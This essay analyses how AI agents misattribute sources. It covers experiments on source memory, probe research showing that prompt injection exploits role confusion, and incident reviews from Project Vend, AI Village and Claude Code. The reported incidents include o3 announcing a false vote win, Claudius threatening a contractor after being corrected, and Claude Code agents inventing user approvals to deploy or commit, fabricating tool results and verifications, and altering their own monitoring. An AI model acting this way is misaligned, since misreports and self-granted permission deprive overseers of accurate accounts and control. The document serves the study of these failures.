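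Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted this kind of experiment for machines. They tested six open models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, in two sizes, each with and without a kind of training that prepares a model to run on less precise numbers. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. The word pairs came from an earlier study of people. Each trial had four parts:

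1. The model received either a complete pair, and had to copy the second word, or only the first word, and had to supply a second word of its own.
2. It rated how closely the two words were related.
3. It said whether the second word was external (supplied to it) or internal (its own).
4. It rated its confidence in that answer from 1 to 6.

In the first experiment, each model did all this immediately, either in a single reply or over four consecutive turns. Every model correctly identified all of its own words. Ranjan and colleagues attribute the perfect score to the words still being in the recent text, so the model only had to look them up.

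The score also overstates the models' ability, because in most cases they leaned towards answering "internal". Results for supplied words varied much more. Llama 3.3 got 94.4% of them right in a single reply and 100% over four turns, while the smaller standard Gemma got only 47.9% over four turns, labelling about half of the supplied words as its own.

Some of these errors began before the model judged the source, when it wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one. The paper calls this a reading hallucination. The smaller Gemma did this on 63.2% of the supplied words when it answered in a single reply. Once a model has replaced the supplied word with its own, it is hard to say what the correct source would be. But copying errors don't explain all the mistakes. Over four turns, the same Gemma miscopied only 10.4% of the words, but its accuracy in judging the source of the words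 it had copied correctly fell from 100% to 53.5%.

The second experiment added a delay. The model worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before it had to say where each second word had come from. In half of the runs, it was also told after each trial whether its answer was right. Ranjan and colleagues ran each combination 200 times per model and collected 72,000 judgments. The table gives the average accuracy over all six models, and its last column is the simple mean of the previous two.

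| Condition | Correct on supplied words | Correct on own words | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| Both together | 66.4% | 47.6% | 57.0% |

The models' advantage on their own words had reversed. Models that had been perfect on these words just after writing them now got fewer than half right, and did better on the supplied words. This time copying errors explained little of the problem. Even when the models had copied the supplied words correctly, they were right about only 79.1% of them without feedback.

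Feedback closed the gap between the two kinds of words, but on average the models were no better at telling them apart. They gained about 18 points on their own words and lost about 20 on the supplied ones. Feedback also made copying errors more common, with odds 3.7 times as high. Ranjan and colleagues point out that the models learned only whether an answer was wrong, not why.

### What a score below 50% means

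The models identified only 38.5% of their own words correctly and attributed the other 61.5% to the outside. Random guessing between the two answers would get about half right, so the models must have leaned towards "external". They also gave that answer for 76.3% of the supplied words. A model that always answered "external" would score 100% on supplied words and 0% on its own without being able to tell them apart. The larger Gemma with the special training came close to this, attributing all of its own words to the outside in 376 of its 400 runs without feedback.

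Psychologists separate the ability to tell two things apart from the habit of favouring one answer with a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"). Here it is

*d′* = *z*(share of own words called internal) − *z*(share of supplied words called internal)

where *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A model that called 84% of its own words internal, and 16% of the supplied words, would have a *d′* of about 1 − (−1) = 2. A model that gave the answer "internal" equally often for both would have a *d′* of zero, however high it scored on one of them.

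Without feedback, most of the models had a *d′* near zero, meaning they could hardly tell their own words from supplied words after a delay. They scored above half on supplied words mainly because they favoured the answer "external". Only Llama 3.3 had a *d′* well above zero, at 2.01 in the shorter runs and 1.62 in the longer ones.

The simpler explanation for the reversal is that the models didn't know where the words came from and guessed "external". Ranjan and colleagues instead take it as support for Johnson and Raye's model, because supplied words should have richer perceptual and contextual features that help once the easy lookup is gone. But using that richer evidence should also have made the models better at telling the two kinds of words apart.

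With feedback, the smaller standard Gemma's *d′* fell to −0.95 in the shorter runs, which means that it called supplied words internal more often than its own words. This is stranger than favouring one answer, because a model that gets the sources backwards this consistently must have some information about them. Reversing every answer would improve its score.

The direction of the error matters for an agent. If it attributes its own words to an outside source, it treats a budget it made up as one that somebody gave it. With the opposite error, it may treat a customer's instruction as an earlier idea of its own that it is free to drop. After a delay and without feedback, the models mostly made the first mistake, as people do. But they had made the second more often when the text was recent, so the direction isn't a fixed trait of a model.

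### Confidence without accuracy

In the first experiment, models were less confident in their wrong answers, which would help in spotting errors, but this connection disappeared after the delay. Ranjan and colleagues compared right and wrong answers within each run and found an average difference in confidence of 0.001 points on the six-point scale. That average combines two tiny, opposite effects, as confidence was 0.06 points higher for right answers without feedback and 0.06 points lower with it. How confident an answer sounded depended far more on which model gave it than on whether it was right.

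Even the best model, Llama 3.3, had this problem. With feedback, its *d′* rose to 2.28 in the shorter runs. But if one picked one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, the wrong one would usually have the higher confidence (a score of 0.34, where 0.5 means no connection). This was largely because Llama was more confident about one of the two kinds of words than the other, since within the supplied words its confidence became a better guide to accuracy.

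People aren't reliably better than language models. In the human study that used the same words, participants were just as certain when they attributed an imagined word wrongly as when they attributed it correctly. If an operator asks an agent "Are you sure the customer approved this?", a firm yes is therefore weak evidence that the customer did.

### Who a model takes to be speaking

Unlike human memory, a language model's input has role labels that mark the source of every passage. Many models also have a separate label for their private reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigates whether models make much use of these labels by examining the numbers that a model computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word).

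They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property of the text from those internal numbers. A probe trained on ordinary conversations might learn to recognise style and learn nothing about labels, because the two always occur together there. For example, text with the user label asks questions and text with the reasoning label sounds like someone thinking, so the probe could tell them apart just by recognising questions.

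Ye and colleagues therefore took neutral passages from the web and made five copies of each, labelled as system, user, reasoning, assistant (the model's reply) or tool text. They ran the copies through a model and trained a probe to identify each token's label from the model's internal activations. Because the copies differed only in their labels, the probe could learn only how the label changed those activations. For any new text, the probe gives the probability that the model represents a token as user text, as its own reasoning, and so on.

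Ye and colleagues first tried the probe on a short conversation about growing tomatoes with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. They then removed all the labels. A probe that had learned only about labels should then have failed, but the average was still 83%. When they put the whole conversation under the user label, the averages for the reasoning passages were 85% for reasoning and only 2% for user.

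So inside the model, text that sounds like reasoning has much the same effect as text labelled as reasoning, and when style and label conflict, style has the stronger effect. The result held for other roles and models. Ye and colleagues put 200 real conversations under the tool label, as if an agent had read them on a web page. In four open models, messages written by users still registered as user text with a probability of 76 to 88%, and as tool output with at most 20%. The false label had even less effect on text in the model's own style, which registered as the model's own reply with a probability of 85 to 98%.

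The later a passage came in the text, the less it registered as system instructions, and adding system labels didn't change this.

People also infer where a statement came from by considering which source would be likely to make it. The study *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who concludes that he must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. Such guesses are usually right, because most statements are typical of their source, but they go wrong when a statement is unusual for its source.

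Ye and colleagues tested only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Their simple probes can find only information that a model stores in a simple form, so a model might keep track of the label in a way the probes miss. The labels did have some effect, such as lowering the user probability from 99.7% to 87.6% when text in gpt-oss-20b was falsely labelled as tool output. Still, the probe measurements predicted how well attackers could exploit the confusion. Attacks succeeded more often when the model registered planted text more strongly as coming from a trusted role.

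If a model relies more on a message's style than on its label to judge who wrote it, an agent that writes its own user messages may later mistake them for the user's because they sound like a user. This could happen without an attacker. Ye and colleagues did not test this case, but their results make it plausible.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Unlike a person, an agent can reread its past, as long as the text is still in its context window. In the word test, the supplied words appeared in the messages to the model, and the model's own words appeared only in its replies, so a text search would have answered every question correctly. The model failed in the second experiment even though the answers were in its context, which is odd by human standards.

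A short context window may have contributed to the models' poor results in the longer runs, but it probably isn't the main explanation, because most of the models were near chance in the shorter runs too. Ranjan and colleagues left the window at the default length set by the software that ran the models. If that was too short for the longer runs, the earliest words would have dropped out.

Language models can use only some of the clues that people use to judge a source. People remember heard and imagined words as sounding different, but "needle" is the same token whether the user or the model wrote it, so the model has to rely on the label, the position and the surrounding text. The words themselves may help a little, because the models rated the pairs they had completed about 13 points out of 100 higher for relatedness than the pairs they had received. Mental effort is harder for a model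 to use as a clue, because inventing a name takes roughly the same amount of computation as copying a real one, and the finished text doesn't show which the model did. The nearest thing to a record of effort is the model's written reasoning, if the harness keeps it.

In Finke's experiment, the images that people later confused with things they had seen were the ones they had formed without effort. Inventing a placeholder name also takes almost no effort, which makes it easier to understand why o3 later mistook its own placeholders for real data.

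An agent loses the advantage of labels when it reads notes that summarise a conversation without recording who said what. It then has to infer the source from the content, as people do, but with fewer clues.

Repetition also seems to affect people and agents differently. Johnson, Raye and Durso (1980), in *Reality monitoring*, had people hear the last word of a sentence or fill it in silently. Filling in a word twice rather than once made people less likely to think later that they had heard it, presumably because the second time left more traces of their own thinking. By contrast, when Village agents searched for a nonexistent document, their own log entries about the search strengthened their belief that the document existed.

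However, an agent can make a much better slow check than a person. The man who remembers Frank at the party can only compare one memory with another, whereas an agent can open the original message if the harness has kept it and something prompts the agent to look.

### From word lists to working agents

The word test used six fairly small models, and the much more capable ones that companies now use for their agents may do better. Llama 3.3 did far better than the smaller Gemma models. But Llama 4, the largest model in the test, did only about as well as the small ones on several measures. Llama 4 consists of many smaller networks and uses only some of them for each token, so Ranjan and colleagues suspect that the size of the active part matters more than the total size. This is only a guess, because the test covered just six models from two families.

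The task is also very different from what agents do. The runs had at most 40 trials, with no tools, no notes and nothing at stake, while a long-horizon agent may take thousands of steps. People in the human experiments could answer "new" for words that never came up, but the models had no such option. The test therefore measures whether a model misattributes something in the conversation, but not how often it "remembers" a message that nobody wrote, which is how many confabulations begin. Every judgment also answers a direct question, so the test is at best a model of provoked confabulation. An agent that goes looking for an imaginary colleague usually does so without anyone asking where the colleague came from.

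A short delay cut the models' accuracy on their own words from 100% to 47.6%, which is worse than a coin toss. A test on recent text can therefore badly overstate how well a model will do later. An operator who checks an agent by asking who sent the last message learns very little about what the agent will believe after a day of work. The drop is more informative than the 47.6% figure itself, which doesn't measure how often a working agent confuses its own ideas with a user's.

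A single common word has hardly any style, so the word test gives some reason to doubt that models lose track of their own words because they go by style and ignore the labels. The two studies also used different models, so nobody yet knows whether the models that fail the word test are the ones in which style overrides the label. One could find out by running the probes on an agent's transcript and checking what they show when the agent first attributes its own text to a user.

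## Classifying an incident from the agent's logs

By the time anyone notices that an agent is relying on something that never existed, the agent may have mentioned it dozens of times. Its notes, its messages and sometimes its colleagues' notes all seem to confirm the invention. A reviewer therefore has to work backwards to the first mention, then forwards to see what the agent did because of the invention.

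### What to record

A reviewer can classify most incidents in five steps:

1. Find the first appearance of the false fact. Search for the name, number or file in everything the harness kept, including the agent's reasoning, its notes and other agents' messages. If the earliest result is a note, read what the agent was doing just before it wrote the note, because consolidation can turn a guess or a placeholder into a fact.
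2. Read what came just before the first appearance. Look for a question, an empty form field or a step in the task that needed a fact of this kind.
3. Look for real material behind the claim. The agent may have moved something true to the wrong person, place or time, or there may be nothing behind it at all.
4. List the actions that rested on the false fact, including things the agent left undone and things other agents did.
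5. Record what the agent did when someone contradicted it. It may have dropped the claim, repeated it, defended it with a new invention or simply carried on.

Later accounts are unreliable about when a confabulation first appeared, even when the people who ran the agents wrote them. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* says that o3 invented its list of 93 contacts after the staff had told the agents to stop looking for a venue and pick a park. In AI Digest's timeline, the agents were already referring to the list on Day 63, a week before that instruction. The order affects the classification because a guest list would have met an immediate need once the agents had a park, but a week earlier they were still looking for a venue. Checking the original chat log is the only way to tell which account is right.

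The second step also requires the full log. On its first day in the Village, OpenAI's o4-mini announced that the group's story was about 4,500 words long, although it had never opened the draft. The director replied that it was fine not to know all the answers to questions, which suggests that somebody had asked. The timeline quotes the reply but no question, so a reviewer would have to check the lines above o4-mini's claim in the full log for one.

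In the third step, a reviewer sometimes finds that every detail of a false claim is true of someone else. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an essay about one confusing day in the Village, describes such a case. At 10:41 one morning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the group that, as it had mentioned earlier, a reader named Zack M. Davis had left a philosophical question on its blog. In fact, Claude Opus 4.5 had mentioned the question 12 minutes before, and the question was on Opus's blog. Sonnet looked for the comment on its own blog, did not find it, and reported the discrepancy to the group at 10:54. This was a failure of source monitoring, because the comment was real and Sonnet was wrong only about whose blog it was on and who had mentioned it.

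### When a prompt counts as a demand

One could object that nothing an agent invents is spontaneous, because a language model produces output only when the harness sends it a prompt.

Schnider and his colleagues avoided a milder version of this problem by asking whether the patient had ever acted on a confabulation. This test works less well for agents. A patient who packs a suitcase is doing more than talking, but an agent does nearly all its work by producing text, so an email that mentions an imaginary colleague is both a statement and an action. Agents also readily act on invented answers to direct questions, for example by typing a made-up phone number into a form that requires one. Under this test, a reviewer would have to classify almost every confabulation by an agent as spontaneous.

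It is more useful to record the trigger and the action separately. To classify the trigger, a reviewer can cross out the false claim and check whether anything in the log required the agent to supply that information. If removing the claim leaves a question unanswered, a required field empty or the next step of the task impossible, the confabulation is provoked; otherwise it is spontaneous. The harness's routine prompt to take another action does not count as such a requirement, because any action would satisfy it.

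The rule is ambiguous when the task is broad. An agent that has to bring 100 people to a park needs guests, so the task loosely requires contacts, but it does not require an existing list of 93 names. A sensible threshold is to count a task as a demand only if the agent could not take its next step without a fact of that kind. Reviewers may still disagree about what the next step was.

Consolidation is another borderline case. The harness asks the agent to write down what matters from its recent work, and the agent records a meeting that never took place. A note without the meeting would have been acceptable, so the confabulation is spontaneous. If the note's template has a heading such as "People contacted today", it no longer counts as spontaneous, because the heading may push an agent that contacted nobody to fill the space.

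Agents also ask themselves questions. A model may write "Who handles restocking?" in its reasoning and then supply a name. The model's own question plainly led to the name, and nobody else asked for it. Such a case is best marked as self-prompted, because changing what users ask would not prevent it.

Finally, something the agent sees can prompt a false belief without requiring a response, as pictures of foreign cities did for Belli's patient with the imaginary journeys. A reviewer should note the cue but still classify the confabulation as spontaneous.

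If the rule doesn't settle the classification, the reviewer can answer "unclear", as long as they record the possible trigger. Forcing a choice can lead to the wrong fix. For example, an operator who believes a question prompted the confabulation will reword the question or allow "none" as an answer, which won't help if the agent would have made the same claim unprompted.

### Claudius and the security meeting

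Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claudius, an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, whose employees restocked the fridge.

Some of Claudius's information about its situation was false from the start, and a reviewer should account for this before blaming the model. Anthropic correctly told Claudius that it was "a digital agent" and that people at Andon Labs could do physical work for an hourly fee. But it also told Claudius that it was communicating with customers by email, when it was actually using Slack, a workplace chat service. Claudius also didn't know that Andon Labs was playing the part of the wholesalers, or that its email tool could not send real email. If Claudius had told a customer that it had just emailed a wholesaler, that would have been an honest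 mistake.

Claudius took payments through the payment app Venmo, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that it had invented. The confabulation was probably provoked, because a customer who wants to pay has to know where to send the money. However, Anthropic does not quote the exchanges, so Claudius may have volunteered the details before anyone needed them. The invention was partly true, since Claudius did accept Venmo. It was also an ordinary detail, and customers had no obvious way to tell that it was wrong.

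The stranger events took place within a day. On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking plans with Sarah from Andon Labs. Nobody named Sarah worked there. Restocking and Andon Labs were real, and Claudius regularly dealt with people from the company, but as far as anyone knows, there was no real conversation that it could have misremembered. Anthropic mentions no question or task that called for a name. On this evidence, Claudius's invention of Sarah was spontaneous, though the full log might show that someone had just asked who was handling the restocking.

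A real Andon Labs employee pointed out that Sarah did not exist. Claudius replied irritably and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". It treated the correction as a reason to distrust Andon Labs, the one party that could have confirmed that Claudius had made Sarah up.

That night, Claudius claimed that it had visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, in person to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. The claim is the most outlandish of the series, but it came up in an argument about whether Claudius's account of its dealings with Andon Labs was true. It therefore looks like a secondary confabulation, invented to support that account, much as Henry made up the story about adopted children to defend his first mistake. A reviewer who assumed that bizarre claims were spontaneous and ordinary ones provoked would misclassify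 both this event and "Sarah".

The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This time the false claim was about its plans. Customers may have asked about delivery, but there is no sign that anyone asked about clothes, so at least that detail was spontaneous. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. Instead of responding as they wanted, Claudius became alarmed and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its own instructions described it as a digital agent, which was enough to show that the claim was false.

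Claudius then realised that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic security at which someone told it that, as a joke, it had been modified to believe it was a real person. No such meeting took place. Claudius gave this explanation to the employees and went back to running the shop.

This last event is hard to classify, and a reviewer should mark its trigger as unclear. The employees were baffled and Claudius had no explanation, so the situation arguably called for one. But Anthropic does not report that anyone asked, and an explanation did not have to include a meeting. The account Claudius gave also had some basis in fact, since the date was right and Claudius had tried to contact security.

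The invented meeting ended the episode, but Claudius had replaced one false belief with another and written the new one in its notes. Unless someone deleted the entry, a later session could have read it as a record of a real event. An operator who watched only Claudius's behaviour would have thought the problem was solved.

Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the confusion or how Claudius recovered. It mentions that Claudius had discovered some of the deceptions in the setup, such as the use of Slack. This may have contributed, because an agent that finds false statements in its instructions has less reason to believe the true ones, including the statement that it is software. The instructions may also have contributed by giving it a name and a "home office", which would suit a human shopkeeper. Neither suggestion explains Sarah in particular. The obvious test would be to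 run the shop again with honest instructions, since a single episode with one agent offers nothing to compare.

### The budget, the phone and the 93 contacts

According to the AI Village's own account, o3 invented three things while the agents were organising their live event in 2025. Other agents came to rely on these inventions, and they tended to take claims at face value and write them into their memories.

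The first thing o3 invented was a budget. In the early hours of the project, it began searching for a venue with money that nobody had given it. The search required knowing how much the group could spend, which was nothing, but o3 could have asked the staff or looked only for free places. AI Village does not report what o3 was responding to, so the trigger is unclear. Because of the invented budget, the agents pursued venues they could not afford. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was already negotiating with one when it learned that the venue cost $7,500. In 26 days of looking, o3 sent only one email to a venue.

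The trigger for the phone is easier to identify. The Oakland library had not answered the agents' emails, and Claude Opus 4 concluded that they would have to call. None of the agents had a voice. Opus recognised that it could not call, and Sonnet asked the staff to do it, but o3 insisted that it had a phone and that the team could rely on it. This was a provoked confabulation, because the task seemed to need someone who could call. Three agents faced the same demand and only one invented a phone, so the demand alone does not explain the confabulation. A user solved the problem by pointing out that the agents could book online.

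The contact list is the best candidate for a spontaneous confabulation. AI Village writes that o3 invented it "for no apparent reason", along with a "personal alumni slack", supposedly a chat group of former classmates or colleagues. The event needed guests, but nobody had asked for an existing list, and the agents could have kept promoting the event and collecting sign-ups without one. If the list appeared just as the agents started inviting people, the case for calling the confabulation provoked is somewhat stronger.

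From then on, the incident looks different for each agent. When o3 told Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the agents' story. Sonnet had no reason to think that o3 had made the list up, so its belief in the list began as an honest mistake. But the shared drive now contained a file with the right name, and a reviewer who started there might have concluded that the list had existed and someone had deleted its contents.

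All four agents searched for the missing names for two hours a day over four days, matching the eight hours Tekofsky reports. They kept searching even though several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Opus then tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and produced one made up of the agents themselves and the helpdesk. Sonnet made a similar list that also included three venues, and o3 eventually added some local media outlets. The invented list had thus gradually filled with real addresses. In the end the agents accepted that the original had never existed.

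Much of the spread came from agents agreeing with each other, but they also had what looked like evidence. o3 reported hashes for nonexistent files, and a hash would normally show that someone had opened the file. Kozobarich describes an experiment in which agents heard other agents give persuasive but false evidence about facts they could have checked, and later adopted the false claims as memories. A reviewer should therefore record what each agent had seen before it accepted the claim, since believing a convincing hash is a more reasonable mistake than just going along with other agents.

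Another incident was a clear case of an answer invented on request. Users had urged the agents to vote on whether o3 should stay in charge of the event. When the users asked for the results, o3 reported, without checking, that it had won. Sonnet looked at the votes and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3, as Tekofsky recounts. The users' question prompted the answer, but the answer also suited o3, so a reviewer has to consider whether o3 knew it was making the numbers up.

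### A computer that o3 did not have

The same model also invented equipment in ordinary conversations. Transluce, an AI research lab, tested an early version of o3 and published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* in April 2025. The model had no tool for running code but often claimed to have used one. In one conversation, it gave a user a supposed prime number and described the program it said it had used to check the number. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed an error in copying the result. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

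These are provoked confabulations. Users asked for results that would normally require running a program, and then asked how o3 had got them. Without the imaginary computer, their questions have no answer. The copying error is a secondary confabulation, because o3 invented it to defend the earlier claim.

Transluce suggested that o3 has difficulty answering honestly when a user asks how it reached an answer because the system discards the model's private reasoning after each reply. The model can no longer see what it did, so it has to work out a plausible method from the answer alone. This hypothesis does not explain why o3 so rarely said that it didn't know.

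In these conversations, o3 could only talk about its invented laptop, and each user could end the matter by closing the chat window. In the Village, o3 made a similar claim about a phone to colleagues who were planning calls. Both inventions had the same kind of trigger, and the harm depended mostly on who heard them and what those people could do next.

### What later runs found

The Claudius and o3 incidents involved models released in early 2025. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers the same shop under Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It describes better business results and reports no repeat of the identity episode. Anthropic had changed the model, the instructions and the tools, so it is unclear which change helped, or whether the episode would not have recurred anyway because it was rare.

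Most of the shop's remaining problems had a different origin. While customers were voting on a name for a new AI manager, an employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius believed this without any evidence. After more persuasion, it announced that the man who had proposed the name was now the chief executive, and the staff had to take back control. Tracing the false vote count back through the log leads to the employee's claim, so it was a gullible but honest mistake. The appointment went beyond what Claudius had been told, as it seems to have confused naming a manager with choosing one.

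The Village's staff removed o3 after it had spread false information for months, and newer models invented fewer resources. But as late as August 2026, an agent there reached a false conclusion about its own past. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a timestamped reconstruction by the viewer floomf2653, shows how Opus 4.5 came to think that someone had hacked it.

Another agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had taken out a loan on the prediction market Manifold and did not have enough money to repay it. On 6 August, Opus 4.5 relayed a request from the users that Opus 4.6 send all its money to the lender. Opus 4.6 refused. Opus 4.5 told two of the users to contact Opus 4.6 directly from then on, but forgot to tell the third, aydi. Opus 4.5's conversation with aydi therefore ended with the request.

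That afternoon GLM-5.2, an agent whose job was to look after the others' wellbeing, told the group that Opus 4.6 was the target of a coordinated pressure campaign. Someone really had broken into Opus 4.6's account that day. The next morning Opus 4.5 reread its messages to aydi, which contradicted the story the agents now shared. Opus 4.5 did not remember sending them and wondered whether it had been hacked. GLM-5.2 agreed, and a draft article by three of the agents described the messages as an impersonation.

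No question prompted this belief, so it was spontaneous, with the old messages as a cue. Opus 4.5 disowned something it had done, which is the opposite of the mistake the Village's agents made when they believed in a contact list that did not exist. Almost everything it based the belief on was real, including a break-in, a demand for money and a message in its own outbox. floomf2653 could correct the belief only by comparing what Opus 4.5 had sent to each of the three users.

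The same incident began with a different kind of false claim. Opus 4.6 hallucinated that the tennis player Jannik Sinner had won two Grand Slam titles, and ended up holding bets on him that it could not easily sell. This was an ordinary hallucination about the outside world, even though it cost the agent money.

The table classifies these events by the rule above.

| Event | Type | Trigger | Action |
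|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius's payment account | Probably provoked | Customers needed somewhere to send money | Told customers to pay into it |
| Claudius's talk with "Sarah" | Spontaneous | None reported | Threatened to replace Andon Labs when corrected |
| Claudius's visit to Evergreen Terrace | Provoked, secondary | Dispute over its dealings with Andon Labs | None reported beyond the claim |
| Claudius's blazer and deliveries | Spontaneous | None reported | Promised deliveries; tried to email security when challenged |
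| Claudius's meeting with security | Unclear | Possibly the need to explain itself | Recorded it, told employees and resumed work |
| o3's budget | Unclear | Possibly the venue search | Looked for venues the group could not afford |
| o3's phone | Provoked | The group needed someone to call a library | Told the group to rely on it for calls |
| o3's vote results | Provoked, possibly deliberate | Users asked for the results | Announced that it had won |
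| o3's 93 contacts | Spontaneous | No specific request; the event needed guests | Sent Sonnet to find the list; four agents searched for four days |
| o3's own computer (Transluce) | Provoked | Users wanted results and asked how o3 got them | None possible without tools |
| Sonnet 4.5's blog comment | Spontaneous, misplaced truth | A colleague's message served as a cue | Searched its own blog |
| Opus 4.5's hacked account | Spontaneous, misread truth | Its own old messages served as a cue | Three agents drafted an article about an impersonation |

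## Agents that invent user messages and tool results

A coding agent relies on the user's messages and the results of its tools, and it should never write either itself. In 2026, programmers reported that some agents had given themselves an order and then taken it for the user's, and that others had described the output of commands that had never run. Inventing a colleague mostly wastes time, but inventing an approval can lead an agent to publish or delete something, because agents treat the user's word as permission.

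### Orders the user never gave

Most of the reports concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In the best-known case, described in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026), the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked the agent to preview an article he was writing and list its five worst typos. The agent found five real ones. It then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and published the article with the typos. When Dwyer asked whether it had really just done that, it answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then fixed the typos and published the article again.

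Dwyer had turned off the permission prompts for risky commands. With the prompts on, the harness would normally have waited for him to approve the deployment, whatever statements the agent had attributed to him.

Another time, the agent had finished only part of a search for cheap flights. It asked Dwyer whether to rerun the search for the missing routes, then answered as Dwyer, "That's enough, thanks!" The invented reply also said that he would check the Paris route himself. The agent then stopped, leaving the search unfinished.

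Dwyer saw this a few times on one day in January, then not again for months. In April, Dwyer's *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026) collected similar cases from other users. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", an order to get rid of a machine with an expensive AI chip, and then claimed the user had given it. In another, Claude asked whether to commit its progress (record the changes in the project's history) and treated its own answer as the user's approval.

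### Messages during unattended work

Dwyer was at his keyboard, but Edward James Young and a collaborator saw the same failure when no user was taking part. They had left Claude Code running in a loop to monitor the training of AI models, Young reports in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*. Between checks, it sometimes wrote itself a message that began with the label "Human", and then acted on it. Some of these messages contained instructions to change how it monitored the runs, which it followed. They saw this with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

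Someone who replied to Young posted part of a log from late March. In it, Opus 4.6 asked whether it should commit a change and update a file of standing instructions. The harness then reported that a background agent had finished an experiment. The next message approved the commit and chose a new default setting for future experiments. The user interrupted to say he hadn't typed it. The agent replied that the message "appeared as if it came from you but wasn't yours", and that it had changed nothing.

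This agent backed down when challenged, while Dwyer's stood by its claim. The wording of the challenge may explain the difference, because this user flatly denied writing the message. Either way, a reviewer needs the raw log, because an agent's later account of who wrote a message is poor evidence. The agent may simply be agreeing with the user.

### Output from commands that never ran

Reports of invented tool output increased at the end of May 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) summarises several reports from Claude Code's public issue tracker. Its writer maintains free tools for catching such errors and sells a handbook on them, so he has an interest in the problem looking serious. He describes the sequence as follows:

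1. The model requests several tool calls at once, for example to run a test and edit two files.
2. One of the calls fails, and the harness cancels the others.
3. The cancelled calls return nothing, or only a notice of cancellation.
4. The model reports the output it expected, such as a passed test or a saved file.

The most direct report is issue 63538, whose title says the model fabricates tool output "and even a user instruction" when a batch of calls is partly cancelled or seems empty. In issue 63884, the model started reporting results before its parallel tasks had finished. Users said these problems went away, or became far rarer, when they switched back to Opus 4.7. The harness had stayed the same, so if they were right, it was not the whole cause.

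In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, therealjhuber gives a more detailed record. He had moved a long project from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 a day or two earlier. In his project, Claude wrote code and OpenAI's agent Codex reviewed it. In the early hours of 30 May, Claude sent two commands together, one to merge a change and one to read Codex's verdict on it. The verdict was "blocked", but the merge had already gone through.

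Five minutes later, Claude wrote a note saying that a file it had read contained a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in text for an agent to find. There was no such instruction, and Claude withdrew the note after searching for it and finding nothing. Twelve minutes after that, it told the user about the attack again, this time with the exact command the attacker had supposedly planted, and asked him how to proceed. He chose to investigate, then asked whether the attack was real, and Claude admitted that it was not.

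He then asked for a handover document and told Claude not to hallucinate. Claude wrote in it that a command had returned a long run of consecutive numbers, when it had in fact returned an empty list. Claude caught this mistake itself on rereading.

The user thinks an attack was the easiest explanation for Claude to produce because the project's instructions were full of warnings about prompt injection. The session was also very long, and the harness had repeatedly summarised it. This account may be unreliable because Claude, which had just made three things up, wrote most of it and picked the quotations from its own transcript, though the user vouches for it.

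Some false results that agents report are based on real output. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents cases in which Claude Code killed a command that had timed out, and a later summary recorded the partial output as a confirmed result. The agent invented only the success. A reviewer who finds the same figures in the terminal log might wrongly conclude that the result was sound.

According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic's report on that model includes two related failures from the company's own tests. In one, Claude claimed to be monitoring proposed code changes when it was not. In the other, it fabricated a verification.

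### Harness or model

Dwyer at first blamed the harness. He thought Claude Code was labelling the model's internal reasoning as user messages, which would explain why the model so confidently attributed the order to him. If so, the model had correctly read a false label. After readers reported similar behaviour in other programs, including ChatGPT's website, he added that several people doubted his explanation.

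The harness can attach the wrong label. In the notes for one Claude Code release, Anthropic says it fixed a fault that made the program treat messages from scheduled tasks and other software as keyboard input. Such a message could approve a pending action in auto mode, where software makes many of the decisions the user would otherwise make.

Even when the harness works as designed, the "user" label covers much more than what the user writes. *F 002 claude user role is not human* (2026) found that a human had plausibly typed only 13.3% of the entries labelled "user" in a collection of Claude Code logs. The rest were mostly tool results and stored instructions that the harness had inserted. Anthropic's developer interface also deliberately treats tool results as user messages, so neither a model nor a reviewer can tell from the label alone that a person wrote a message.

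But the model must have written "Those are all intentional actually", because the sentence responds to a particular list of typos, whereas a harness inserts stock phrases and moves text around. A wrong label can explain at most why the model later took the sentence for Dwyer's. The sentence also reads like an author replying to an editor, not like reasoning about a task.

A model can easily write the user's reply to its own question, because an answer is the most likely text to follow a question. Normally the model ends its turn with a special marker, and the harness stops it there. If the model instead continues in ordinary text, perhaps typing "Human" itself, it can write both sides of the conversation.

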